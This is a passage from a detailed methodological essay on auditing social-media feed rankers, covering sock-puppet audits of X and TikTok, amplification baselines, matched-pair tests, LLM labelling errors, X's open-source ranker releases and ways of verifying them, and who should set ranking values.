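*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) used a similar list to review 62 audits. This list leaves out donated data and adds "carrier puppets", invented accounts whose actions affect real users. Only eight of the audits concerned recommendations, compared with 25 on search engines. A later review, *WEIRD Audits?* (2024), covered 176 papers.

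*Scraping.* *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) describes an audit that queried r/popular, a public Reddit feed of trending posts, for 11 months. Because the feed is open to everyone, the researchers didn't need to imitate a user convincingly, but their results can't show how a platform ranks posts for a particular person. Scraping can also reveal what a platform holds. Sandvig and colleagues mention a journalist who counted 76,897 micro-genres on Netflix by requesting its category pages one after another, though the count doesn't show which ones Netflix recommends to whom.

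For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 sock-puppet accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024. GPT-4o controlled the accounts according to 14 personas built from census and survey data. For each post, the model chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or do nothing. The accounts recorded more than 200,000 post views.

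Each persona had 80 accounts with the same instructions, but 60 of them showed X a different age, gender or location from the other 20. This separates X's response to a trait from its response to the behaviour that usually goes with that trait. That is hard to do with real people, since 25-year-olds and 55-year-olds also like different posts. Averaged over all personas, only 2 of 18 effects were significant at the 5% level, and neither was significant after correcting for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 estimates were significant, about twice as many as expected by chance. Joint tests also suggested real effects that differ between personas and cancel out in the average. With 20 accounts per group, the individual estimates are too uncertain to show which personas X treats differently.

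*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) argues that automated accounts are useful because no user activity obscures the ranker's starting assumptions. But this also makes them unlike most users' accounts. Morosini's accounts were all new, and their instructions encouraged them to react to at least one post in five. Collecting a feed can also change it. TikTok videos play automatically, which may count as a sign of interest, so *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) collected recommendations without triggering a "watch". It also examined about 60 recommended videos for each of its 25 accounts to check that TikTok had learned the account's intended politics. Without this check, finding no difference between left-wing and right-wing accounts might only mean that the training had failed.

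Milli and colleagues hired 806 Twitter users for their audit. A browser extension covered the screen while it collected tweets from the users' feeds, which reflected their own past behaviour. The ranker might have picked angrier tweets because these users wanted them. Controlling for whom people follow doesn't rule this out, since someone can follow an account and prefer its angriest posts, so the survey also asked about each tweet. Participants had to follow at least 50 accounts and use Chrome, which excluded people who only use the phone app.

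Sandvig and colleagues considered hiring users the most promising design, partly because they thought American computer-crime law made scripted accounts too risky. Morosini and colleagues worked with a law clinic and cite a 2018 court decision to defend their scraping.

Sandvig and colleagues call an audit based on donated data a "noninvasive user audit" and warn against relying on memory, since people misreport their own behaviour. Browser recordings reduce that problem. The recordings in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X came close to this design. They showed the drop in news, from 26.7% to 11.3% of posts, because participants saved both versions of their feed. With only one version, the recordings would have shown what people saw but not why. For example, if older donors see more news, the ranker may favour news for older people, or older people may click on it more.

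### Amplified compared with what?

Once researchers have the feeds, they can calculate amplification:

amplification = share of exposure in the ranked feed ÷ share under the baseline

A value of 1 means no difference. In an invented case, news outlets supply 24% of the posts in someone's ranked feed. The person follows two outlets that each post 18 times a day and 18 friends who each post three times a day, so the outlets write 36 of the 90 daily posts, or 40%. The ranker's candidate pool also includes posts from strangers, and 20% of that pool is news.

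| Baseline | News under the baseline | Amplification of news |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate pool | 20% | 24 ÷ 20 = 1.2 |
| Chronological feed | 40% | 24 ÷ 40 = 0.6 |
| Followed accounts, each counted once | 10% | 24 ÷ 10 = 2.4 |

All three results are correct. The ranker favours news among the posts available to it, the user would see more news after switching to time order, and the two outlets get a larger share than they would if every followed account had an equal one. A platform accused of burying news could quote 1.2 or 2.4, while a publisher could quote 0.6.

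The candidate pool is the best baseline for isolating what the ranker does, but outsiders rarely see it, so some researchers use the supply of posts instead. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) compared how often 436 politicians from eight parties appeared in the For You feed with how often they posted. This accounts for some parties posting more than others, but it can't distinguish a preference for a party from a preference for posts that get many likes. Only 20% of the posts in that feed came from accounts the test users followed. Comparing it with a chronological feed of followed accounts would therefore mix the effect of ranking with the effect of adding posts from accounts users don't follow.

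Morosini and colleagues give the same warning about their comparison of X's For You feed with its time-ordered Following feed. They report amplification as a percentage change, converted to a ratio in the table.

| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Amplification | Change per 100 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | 1.14 | +5.4 |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 1.23 | +3.5 |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 0.94 (not significant) | −0.4 |
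| Polarising | 14.0% | 1.32 | +4.5 |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 1.39 | +1.5 |

Toxic posts have the highest ratio, but they are rare, so the ranked feed adds only 1.5 of them per 100 posts. An audit should report both the ratio and the number of added posts. The ratio for toxic posts is also an average across users with very different results. It was 1.80 for left-leaning personas and 0.96 for right-leaning ones.

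X's recommendations had probably influenced this baseline as well. GPT-4o chose which accounts to follow from a page of X's suggestions, so the Following feed may have had some of the bias that Lum and Lazovich produced in their simulation. The Following feed contained more than twice as much right-leaning as left-leaning content. In the feeds of Gauthier's real users a year earlier, liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones by about the same factor. Yet both teams found that the algorithmic feed increased the share of right-leaning posts, by 23% and 17%, and changed the left-leaning share much less. Similar results from such different baselines are better evidence of a tilt than either result alone.

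Some auditors use an account's own early feed as the baseline. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) used how often a bot saw videos on its assigned interest before TikTok began to amplify them. It also used an average over several bots, which is steadier than relying on the opening phase of a single run but ignores differences between accounts.

### Changing one property at a time

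Amplification doesn't show which property of a post led to its extra exposure. Angry posts may also be shorter, newer or by better-known authors. A matched pair rules out these other explanations because its two posts differ in only one property. Researchers have long tested employers for racial discrimination by sending them equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha.

A simple model turns the results into weights:

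log-odds of ranking *i* above *j* = β · (x_i − x_j)

Here x_i lists the properties of post *i*, such as its quality grade and source label, and β contains a weight for each property. The odds are the chance that *i* ranks higher divided by the chance that it ranks lower, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Properties that are the same for both posts cancel out. If all the properties are the same, the log-odds are 0 and each post has a 50% chance of ranking higher.

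Suppose an auditor tests 500 independent pairs of news posts that are identical except that one carries a national newspaper's name and the other a local website's. The newspaper's post is listed first in half the pairs, and it ranks higher in 56% of all 500 pairs. The standard error is √(0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points, and the log-odds are ln(0.56 ÷ 0.44) = 0.24.

To judge whether 0.24 is large, the auditor can compare it with the effect of quality. In a second set of pairs, both posts have the same label, but human readers graded one a step higher for quality. If the better post wins 69% of the time, one step of quality has an effect of 0.80. The newspaper's name therefore has the same effect as 0.24 ÷ 0.80 = 0.30 of a step. A post graded one step lower than its rival would normally win 31% of the time, but with the newspaper's name it would win 36%.

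The 95% interval for the label's value runs from about 0.08 to 0.52 of a step, even if we treat the 0.80 as exact. The auditor can be fairly confident that the preference exists but not about its size.

This calculation fails if the pairs aren't independent. If the auditor had written ten versions of each of 50 stories, and all versions of a story gave the same result, there would be only 50 independent observations. The standard error would be 7 points, and a 56% win rate would be weak evidence. The auditor also needs to balance the order of the posts, since language models often choose by position. The statistical model also assumes that the label adds the same amount at every level of quality. A ranker that used labels only to break ties would violate this assumption, so the auditor should include some pairs in which the local post is better.

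On a live platform, outsiders would have to publish the pairs where real users would see them. Existing copies of the same text, like those in the Bluesky study, avoid this problem, but the accounts that posted them may differ in ways nobody recorded.

### Auditing a ranker that uses an LLM

If a platform let auditors submit posts and receive the ranker's scores, they could test thousands of synthetic pairs without publishing anything. Small preferences take many pairs to detect. At the 5% significance level, about 540 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 56%, but a win rate of 52% requires about 4,900. Both posts in a pair should be written by people or both by a model, since models often favour machine-written text.

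A public chatbot is a poor substitute for access to the ranker. Someone who asks the public version of Grok to grade posts is using their own prompt instead of X's, and perhaps a different version of the model.

Bekavac and Mayer describe X's pipeline as partly non-deterministic now that it includes Grok. Because an LLM's scores can vary from run to run, an auditor should score each post several times. But repetition doesn't help if the platform stores one set of labels per post, as X's September 2025 code did. A mistake in those labels would affect a thousand test accounts in the same way, so the auditor would need more posts rather than more accounts.

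A post's wording can also affect the result. A newspaper's name might raise the rank of a report that begins "The council approved" but not of one that begins "Councillors voted for". An auditor can write several paraphrases of each pair and check whether the preference persists, but should count all the paraphrases of a pair as one story when calculating the standard error.

Platforms can also change a ranker during an audit without announcing it, whether or not the ranker uses an LLM. Andrew Guess and colleagues compared Facebook's ranked feed with a chronological one from September to December 2020, and reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta introduced 63 temporary changes during the experiment to limit misinformation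 about voter fraud after the US election. In separate data from Meta, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around that time.

If that drop applied to the whole experiment, Facebook's usual ranker would have shown only about 22% less untrustworthy content than time order, because 0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78. This is a rough illustration because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the periods don't match exactly. Bagchi and colleagues say that the public still doesn't know the timing and effects of most of the changes. An auditor with a scoring interface could detect some of these changes by submitting the same set of posts every day.

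### Errors in the auditor's own labels

Auditors have to label thousands of posts as political, toxic or informative, and many use an LLM for this. Labeling errors distort the results even when the error rates are the same in every feed. Suppose hostile posts make up 10% of a baseline feed and 20% of a ranked one, so the true amplification is 2. A model that catches 90% of hostile posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 13.5% of the baseline feed and 22% of the ranked one, for a measured amplification of only 1.63.

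An audit can miss a bias that the ranker shares with the model used to label posts. If both treat statistics as a sign that a post is informative, the auditor will find that the ranker favours informative posts, even if readers learn just as much from the first-hand accounts it pushes down. Using a labelling model from another company may not help, because models from different companies often have similar preferences.

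Milli and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with the users' own as a partial check on the model. Morosini and colleagues used an LLM for the political and polarisation labels and checked it against 200 posts they had labelled by hand. If those posts were a random sample, only about 30 would have been polarising, too few to tell whether the model made different mistakes in each feed. An auditor should therefore have people label a separate sample from each feed, with extra posts from rare categories, without telling them which feed a post came from.

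### Comparing two users' feeds

Measures of amplification usually compare two feeds for the same person. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) proposes a way to check whether a platform treats two different users alike. For example, a regulator might require that left-leaning and right-leaning users get similar medical advice about COVID-19.

Two feeds will differ somewhat by chance, so Cen and Shah use a hypothesis test. The auditor takes *m* posts from each feed and estimates the quantities of interest, θ for one user and θ′ for the other. The platform fails if

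(θ − θ′)ᵀ I(θ) (θ − θ′) ≥ (2/m) χ²(1 − ε)

The Fisher information, I(θ), measures how much a post reveals about θ. If θ is a share of posts, I(θ) = 1/[θ(1 − θ)]. The auditor chooses ε, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, and χ² is the cut-off for that rate from a standard statistical table.

Suppose 30% of the COVID-19 posts in one user's feed cite a health agency, compared with 38% in the other's. The left side of the formula is then 0.08² ÷ 0.21 = 0.030. With ε at 5%, the cut-off is 3.84. If the auditor collected 200 posts per feed, the right side is 0.038 and the platform passes. With 400 posts per feed, the right side is 0.019 and the platform fails, even though the gap is the same. A pass based on a small sample is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment.

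The same 8-point gap is easier to detect when the feeds are less varied. If the shares were 5% and 13%, the left side would be 0.135, and the platform would fail even with 200 posts. Cen and Shah conclude that their test gives platforms a reason to diversify feeds. More variety could benefit readers, but it may just make a remaining difference harder to detect.

Cen and Shah intend passing the audit to mean that users' decisions would not reveal which of the two feeds they had seen. In their model, this holds even for a "most gullible user" who takes in everything. Their proof assumes large samples of posts drawn independently of one another, but real feeds often space out posts by the same author. The auditor must also be able to run the ranker on any input, including invented users, whereas outsiders usually have to create accounts and wait, as Morosini and colleagues did.

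Testing many pairs of users produces more false alarms, so Cen and Shah let the auditor accept a certain share of failures. The auditor should also set the sample size beforehand, as in one version of the test in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022), because an auditor who keeps collecting posts until a difference appears will wrongly flag too many platforms.

Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, propose comparing a user's filtered feed with a baseline feed for the same user, such as a chronological one. The baseline then reflects the user's choices instead of a regulator's view of good content. They acknowledge that if a user enjoys conspiracy theories, the baseline would include them, so a platform could pass the audit by continuing to show them.

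### When a platform recognises the auditor

All of these tests assume that the platform treats the auditor like any other user. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies a platform that gives the auditor different answers from the ones its users get. According to the paper, regulators currently have to announce audits in advance, which makes this easier.

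A platform may need to change very few answers to hide a bias from an auditor. Suppose an auditor submits 450 posts in standard German and 50 in dialect, and the ranker recommends 60% of the first group and 50% of the second. The platform can hide the gap by recommending five more dialect posts, which changes 1% of its answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows more generally that manipulation is easier when one group in the test set is small.

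As a defence, the auditor can include "canaries", test posts whose usual treatment the auditor already knows from another source, such as the platform's public interface. With 50 canaries spread at random over the 500 posts, the chance of catching at least one of the five changes is about 40%. If the auditor instead makes half of the dialect posts canaries, 25 in all, the chance rises to about 97%. The platform could avoid these canaries by lowering its recommendations for standard German instead, but it would then have to change 45 answers.

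Auditors who check a platform's answers against reference data must keep that data secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a platform can always choose a set of answers that looks both fair and honest if it knows which answers the auditor would find plausible. In a feed audit, recordings donated by ordinary users could serve as the reference data. If the auditor's sock puppet accounts see much calmer feeds than similar donors do, the platform may have recognised the accounts as fake, or the accounts may have behaved unrealistically.

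There is little direct evidence that platforms deceive auditors this way. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite inconsistent data that Meta gave researchers and the changes to Facebook's ranker during the 2020 experiment. Neither shows an intention to mislead, and the election was an obvious motive for the ranker changes. But Bagchi and colleagues are right that a company could improve its image by changing its ranker during a study, since platforms don't have to register such changes.

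A platform can also game the measurement while treating everyone alike. If auditors count insults with a known classifier, the ranker could favour posts that spell the same insults with symbols. The toxicity score would fall while readers saw just as much abuse. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) proposes grouping posts that do the same harm and giving each post the highest score in its group. This closes the loophole if the auditor groups the posts correctly, but deciding which posts are equally harmful takes judgment. The paper's experiments are synthetic, so the method still needs testing on a real platform.

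### A protocol for an outside audit

For the newspaper example, assuming access to a scoring interface, an auditor could proceed as follows:

1. State a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "The ranker places posts with a national newspaper's name above identical posts with a local website's name."
2. Choose the baseline and explain the choice. For matched pairs it is an even split. For a live feed it could be the candidate pool, time order or the accounts a user follows.
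3. Fix the sample before seeing any results. Here it could be 2,000 separate stories, with the listing order balanced and the texts kept private until the audit is over.
4. Specify the test, including how many times to score each pair and how people will check any labels that come from a model.
5. Set the threshold in advance. The auditor might report a preference only if the whole 95% interval lies above 0.1 of a quality step. The 500-pair result would miss this threshold, because its interval starts at 0.08. The same 56% win rate from 2,000 pairs would pass, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.41.
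6. Repeat the test after every announced update, and on random dates in between to catch unannounced ones. Each round should combine new stories with a small, secret set that stays the same. If results change on the old stories by more than repeated scoring would explain, the ranker has probably changed. If they change only on the new ones, the cause may be the stories.

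## What can code, prompts and access to the model reveal?

An auditor who follows that protocol might find that a ranker places a national newspaper's posts above identical ones from a local website. The result wouldn't show why. The engagement model may predict more likes for the newspaper, or an LLM may give famous names better grades. Each cause needs a different remedy, and someone has to look inside the system to tell them apart.

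Researchers have rarely examined source code when auditing algorithms. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 audits in which only one project had done so, for 59 open-source news apps. Their own study of the code X released in September 2025 appears to be the first systematic code audit of a large platform's feed.

### Walking back from the screen

The release contains about 615,000 lines of code, spread over dozens of services. Reading them all would be impractical, and it would still miss the weights, thresholds and prompts that X left out. Bekavac and Mayer therefore started from the finished feed and worked backwards:

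1. List the parts of the system that X describes as live or recently changed, such as Grok's labels and paid verification.
2. Find the code that assembles the feed and follow its connections to each of those parts.
3. Check that the current feed can reach each part, and set aside code that nothing calls.
4. Trace every signal to its origin, or to the point where the trail leaves the release.
5. Grade how much of each part an outsider can inspect, and record whatever is missing.

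They used X's public statements only to decide where to look, and relied on the code as evidence of how the feed works. They searched the files with Claude's help and checked every claim against the code themselves.

Without the third step, an auditor could have wrongly accused X of hiding rules that it had in fact abandoned. X had rebuilt the feed around one new pipeline but left three old ones in the repository. The old files refer to 36 settings, including 17 engagement weights, that the release doesn't define. X had published all 36 in July 2023, and the current feed no longer runs the code that reads them.

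### Four tiers of inspectability

Bekavac and Mayer sorted the parts of the system into four classes.

| Class | What the release contains | Example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The rule and its settings | The 48-hour age limit | Nothing about the rule itself |
| II: parameter-dependent | The rule, without X's actual settings | The penalty for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow | How strong the rule is in practice |
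| III: interface only | A call to an outside service or model | Grok's labels | How the service reaches its answer |
| IV: opaque | A name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which can get extra routes into the candidate pool | How X chooses the posts |

They also counted 13 dead ends, places where working code depends on something the release lacks. They put three in Class II, six in Class III and four in Class IV. The missing pieces include both ranking models, the program that produces Grok's labels, the definitions of those labels, and the real values of 30 ranking weights. The public code sets all 30 weights to 0, so running it unchanged would give every post a weighted sum of 0.

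The count of 13 doesn't measure how much X withheld, because it depends on how one groups the gaps. All 30 weights count as one dead end, and so do the separate switches for Grok's labels, a second ranking model, the evergreen channels and the logging.

Bekavac and Mayer conclude that the parts that decide filtering and ranking fall into the two least inspectable classes. This is right about the models but too broad for the rest, since the ranking weights are in Class II and the age limit is in Class I. The difference matters because a company can close a Class II gap by publishing a few numbers, but has to open up a model or a service to close a Class III gap.

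### A label's existence, use and effect

One of Grok's 13 annotations labels a post's political inclination, with values that include left, right and neutral. X's engineers wrote next to this annotation that it "does not affect the recommendations", and nothing else in the release contradicts this.

But each time someone loads the feed, the system can log the viewer's user ID and how many posts it served with each label (left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral). This logging is off by default, and outsiders can't see whether X has switched it on. If someone received 300 left-leaning posts and 20 right-leaning ones in a week, anyone reading the log could make a reasonable guess about that person's politics, even if the labels had never affected how posts were ranked.

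X could have a good reason to keep such counts, since it would need something like them to check whether its own feed leans to one side. Bekavac and Mayer could not establish whether X also uses the counts for advertising, user profiles or training other models, because the release does not include those systems. Deleting the label would end the privacy risk, but a ranker trained on users' reactions could still favour one side.

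The code therefore establishes that the label exists, but whether X uses it depends on production settings and on services that nobody outside X can inspect. Reading the code is also not enough to tell how much a rule changes the feed, because the same filter can run constantly and have a large effect or none. Suppose a filter removes 34 of 1,700 candidates, and the feed shows 35 posts. If all 34 would have ranked below 35th place, the viewer sees the same feed as without the filter. If seven of them would have been in the top 35, the filter has replaced a fifth of the feed.

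X's code uses paid verification as a signal, but its effect is now unknown. In March 2023, the code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 release no longer has those boosts, but the author's subscription status is still an input to the model that predicts engagement. It could raise a post's score, lower it or make no difference. To determine its effect in that model, Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking for the model's scores on matched posts with the subscription status switched on and off.

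### When the rule is visible and the definition is not

X's spam filter removes a post from the feed if the filter is on and Grok has labelled the post as spam. Suppose a resident posts the same complaint about parking charges in reply to ten councillors. The complaint should stay if Grok's instructions define spam as unwanted advertising, but should be removed if they define it as repeated text. The filter's code would be the same in both cases, so someone who read only that code could not tell which complaints X removes. Even an auditor who had the prompt and the model would need X's stored labels to find out why a particular complaint disappeared, because Grok might label it differently on a second run.

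A label's name is weak evidence of its definition. Bekavac and Mayer give an example from Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, based on files that a third party had posted online. When Muse can't open certain websites, it receives the explanation "safety blocklist", but the list includes the sites of The New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press. Meta may have a reason for blocking them, but it is unlikely to be safety in the usual sense.

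Code can show how a platform uses a model's judgment even when the judgment itself is hidden. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability*, a blogger's reading of the August 2026 code, describes how X handles coordinated spam in replies. A language model flags suspicious replies, and ordinary code discards the result if the model flagged only one reply or if the original poster has already answered the suspected account. Otherwise, the code sets the reply's ranking score to 0 and adds a label that can limit its visibility.

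Spam detection doesn't run on replies to posts by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers. These accounts therefore don't get its protection, and people who reply to them aren't affected by its mistakes. The code reveals this even though the definition of spam is secret.

### What X's 2026 releases changed

In January 2026, X published a rewritten ranker in a new repository. Bekavac and Mayer didn't examine it, because they had already started their work and X's help pages still referred to the old one. Most of the evidence about the new code comes from journalists and bloggers, at least one of whom used AI to read it, so this evidence is less reliable than a line-by-line audit.

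The January release lacked the ranking weights. The May release added Grox's classifiers and, according to X, a pipeline that outsiders could run from end to end. Aras found that the code for assembling the feed could not compile, because it referred 18 times to a shared module that X had left out. In the copy that Aras examined, the folder for the ranking model Phoenix contained only a description.

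The August release was much fuller. According to Antipov, it added the working ranking weights, the visibility filters, the systems that score spam and abuse, and the code X uses to train and run Phoenix.

| Gap in the 2025 release | State after August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ranking weights | Published |
| Ranking model | Code and a small demonstration model published, full trained model withheld |
| Visibility rules | Largely published, with some files and cut-offs missing |
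| Prompts that define Grok's labels | Withheld |
| The language model that assigns the labels | Not established from the code |
| On/off switches | Many defaults visible, live settings unconfirmed |

The new code reveals some editorial choices. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X applies 26 fewer visibility checks to a post if the viewer follows its author. Some of the extra checks on posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow use classifiers that X tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. X therefore accepts more mistakes against authors trying to reach new readers than against those writing for their followers. Outside auditors might notice that newcomers get less exposure, but they would have trouble tracing this to particular rules.

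The code for Phoenix shows how the model is designed, but not what it learned from X's users, which the real feed depends on. The demonstration model takes up about three gigabytes, and X says in its documentation that the production model is larger, but not by how much. Outsiders can also train a small version on artificial data that X supplies, which lets them check how the design works, for instance whether candidates really can't influence each other's scores. But a model trained on invented clicks can't show whether X's users reward angry posts.

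Missing numbers can even mislead people who run the code. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release, reports that X replaced several severity cut-offs with 9.99. If the scores behind those rules run from 0 to 1, no post could reach the cut-off, and a tester would wrongly conclude that the rules never remove anything.

For an auditor of editorial values, the biggest remaining gap is Grox, because its quality and slop scores depend on prompts and models that X has not released. Grok may not make every judgment. The reply-spam code refers to a model from Google's Gemma family, but Onyx Digital Intelligence couldn't tell from the code which model X runs. Testing Grok therefore might not show an auditor how X detects spam.

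The August code also contains mechanisms that X may not use. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a complete alternative scoring method, tested but switched off, that would judge each post relative to the average of its batch. Another setting, also off by default, would multiply the scores of strangers' posts by 0.00001 for brand-new users, so their feeds would consist almost entirely of posts from accounts they follow. If X switched this setting on for an experiment, the published file might not show it.

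### Is the published code the code that runs?

All these findings describe what X published. Outsiders can't confirm that the code a company discloses is the code it runs, as Joshua Kroll and colleagues pointed out in 2017 (cited in Bekavac and Mayer).

On 15 July 2026, Musk said that X would publish its entire codebase "with no exceptions" after a security review, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026). The article also reported that X would invite outside reviewers to confirm that the published code matched the code on its servers. Hutchinson (2026) noted in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that X's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

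On 25 July, Musk repeated the promise of a third-party audit, and 凤凰网 reported that X had named neither the auditors nor the procedure. The August release did not include the whole codebase. It is unclear whether any outside check has taken place since.

Reviewers could check whether X runs the code it published by compiling that code and comparing the resulting program's hash with the hash of the program on X's servers. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The check works only if compiling the same code always produces the same file, and if the reviewers have reason to trust the hash reported from the servers. It would not cover the prompts, the trained models or the settings, so each of those needs its own hash.

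Reviewers could also replay real feeds. X would save everything the ranker received for each request, and the reviewers would run the published system on a random sample of those requests to see whether it produced the same feeds. They would have to choose the sample after X had served the feeds, or X could use the published code only for the requests it expected them to check. If 1% of feeds came from different code that changed the result, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

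A replay would also have to reproduce any randomness. The 2025 code includes an option, off by default, that randomly varies the ranking weights for each user and day. If X used something similar, reviewers would need the starting numbers of its random generator. They would also need the stored Grok labels.

Any single check would soon be out of date. Musk said in 2023 that X would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but X made only two substantial updates to the old repository over the following two and a half years. Outsiders could tell when their findings applied only if X published a new fingerprint with every change to the live system.

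Fingerprints also work for material that X keeps secret. For example, X could publish the hash of a prompt combined with a long random string. Nobody could read the prompt from the hash, but everyone would see when the prompt changed. A regulator who later received the prompt and the string could confirm that X had not rewritten the prompt since publishing the hash. Only a replay or an inspection of the servers could show that X had used the prompt.

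### Which access answers which question?

In a "black-box" audit, the auditor sees only a system's inputs and outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that auditors also need "white-box" access to the system's internals and "outside-the-box" access to material such as code, documentation and details of deployment. Bekavac and Mayer apply this argument to feeds.

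X's code contains rules that a black-box audit would probably miss. Antipov found a label called "FOR_EMERGENCY_USE_ONLY" that keeps a post out of the home feed, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections. An auditor could test thousands of pairs of posts about parking charges without triggering either rule.

No form of access answers every question, though.

| Access | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
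|---|---|---|
| Documentation | What does the company say the ranker does? | Whether that is true |
| Code and settings | Which rules can affect a post, and how strongly? | How the models judge the post |
| Prompts | What did the company tell the LLM to look for? | How the LLM applies the instructions |
| Scoring interface | Does changing one property change the score? | Whether the change alters real feeds |
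| Trained model | How does the model behave in private tests of any size? | Whether the live feed uses this model |
| Logs | Which posts did the ranker consider, and what did it show? | What a different rule would have shown |
| Internal experiments | What happened to users when the company changed the ranker? | The effects of changes it never tested |

An auditor who wants to know why the national newspaper ranks above the local website could check the prompt for an instruction to trust well-known publishers. But the LLM could favour them without such an instruction. It might do so even if the prompt forbade it, since Khan and colleagues found that telling models not to favour any news source had little effect. The auditor therefore can't rule out a preference by reading the prompt alone.

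With a scoring interface, the auditor could swap the publisher's name and measure the change in the score. The auditor could then use logs to find how often a change of that size decides which post people see. With the interface and logs together, the auditor could probably answer more questions about editorial values than with any other pair in the table, provided the logs include the posts that the ranker rejected.

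Nobody can read a preference for famous newspapers directly from the billions of numbers in a trained model. The main practical advantage of having a copy is that auditors can test it in private. If they send test posts through an interface instead, the platform can see the posts and adjust its answers. With a copy, researchers can also alter the model's internal processing to see which parts affect a score, which an interface wouldn't allow.

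Internal experiments are the most direct evidence of how a ranker affects people, because only the company can change the feed for millions of users at once. But the company decides what to test, and a platform that measured only time spent would have no record of whether a new quality score reduced the reach of local news.

### The case for secrecy

Companies withhold parts of a ranker mainly because competitors could copy valuable work and spammers could use the published rules to avoid detection. Bekavac and Mayer accept that both reasons explain some of the gaps. X gave the second reason for leaving out its prompts.

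The risk of manipulation is most serious for spam. If a published prompt listed identical wording as a sign of spam, spammers would vary their wording. The risk is less serious for a quality score, because some authors who adapt to it will improve their posts.

The trade-secret argument is also weaker for prompts than for the trained model. Pensler reports that X released its August code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets other companies reuse it. X has already given away its weights and the code for training its ranker, so it would struggle to argue that a page of instructions to Grok must be kept from rivals. X has a stronger case for withholding the trained model, because it contains what X has learned from its users' behaviour, which a rival couldn't easily reproduce.

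Outsiders can't judge whether a particular omission is justified, because they can't tell how much harm releasing the material could do without seeing it. Bekavac and Mayer ask X to publish its prompt templates and the accuracy of each type of label. The accuracy figures would be useful even without the prompts. For example, if Grok labelled 1% of 100 million daily posts as spam and 5% of those labels were wrong, it would mislabel 50,000 legitimate posts a day. Publishing that error rate would barely help spammers avoid the label. X could also show the prompts to auditors who agreed to keep them confidential, but authors who had lost readers because of a label would have to trust the auditors' account of what it means.

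## Who may set a ranker's values, and how can they be contested?

The platform, each user, the public as a whole and the regulator all have some claim to choose a ranker's values. An author who learns exactly what X means by "low quality" may still object that X had no right to apply that standard to everyone.

### The platform as editor

The platform's claim to set its ranker's values rests on a comparison with newspapers. Readers don't vote on the front page, and few would want to. A network for scientists and one for comedians should be free to rank the same post differently, and people have more choice if they do. An owner can also correct a mistake quickly because it doesn't need anyone's permission, as when Facebook cut its reshare weight in 2020.

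The comparison between a platform and a newspaper weakens as the platform grows. Readers who dislike one newspaper can buy another, but people who leave a social network lose touch with those who stay. The platform's owner may also profit from ranking some items above others, as American Airlines did from the way it sorted flights. And while an editor can usually explain why a story was rejected, a company that ranks posts with an LLM may not know why the model ranked one above another.

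### The individual user

A feed takes up its reader's time, so the reader has an obvious claim to decide what goes into it. If readers choose for themselves, they don't have to agree on one definition of "informative", and anyone who regrets a setting can quickly change it. In 2020, a Stanford group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed "middleware", independent services that would rank a platform's posts for users. Users could pick a ranker without having to design one.

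Many people never change the settings, though. Most participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had been using X's default feed, even though X offers the time-ordered one next to it. Whoever sets the default therefore decides which ranker most people use.

Users' settings also affect people who have no say in them. Suppose thousands of readers separately ask for "well-written" posts, and the model that handles their requests ranks posts written in dialect lower. People who write in dialect would lose much of their audience, even though no reader asked for that.

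### The public, by vote or by deliberation

In December 2012, about 670,000 Facebook users voted on changes to its governing policies, including one that would abolish such votes, and 88% of them were against the changes. The result would have been binding only if 30% of Facebook's roughly one billion users had taken part, so Facebook made the changes anyway.

The organisers of a citizens' assembly draw a few hundred people by lot, so it doesn't need a high turnout. They pay the members to hear evidence and debate it for several days, then ask them for a recommendation. Aviv Ovadya, who works on the governance of technology, has proposed such assemblies for platforms' most contentious decisions. They suit questions that take time to understand, such as how much news to sacrifice for a less hostile feed.

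An assembly can't review millions of labels, however, and its organisers can steer the outcome by choosing the questions and experts. It is also hard to say which public should decide for a platform that people use in nearly every country.

### Ranking for agreement across divides

In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Luke Thorburn (2023) suggest another way to give the public a say, by building its reactions into the ranking. A "bridging" system is meant to increase trust and understanding between groups that disagree. One method is to promote content that is approved of by people who usually disagree with each other.

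X's Community Notes uses this method to decide which user-written notes to show under misleading posts. The core of it is a formula that the system fits to people's ratings of the notes:

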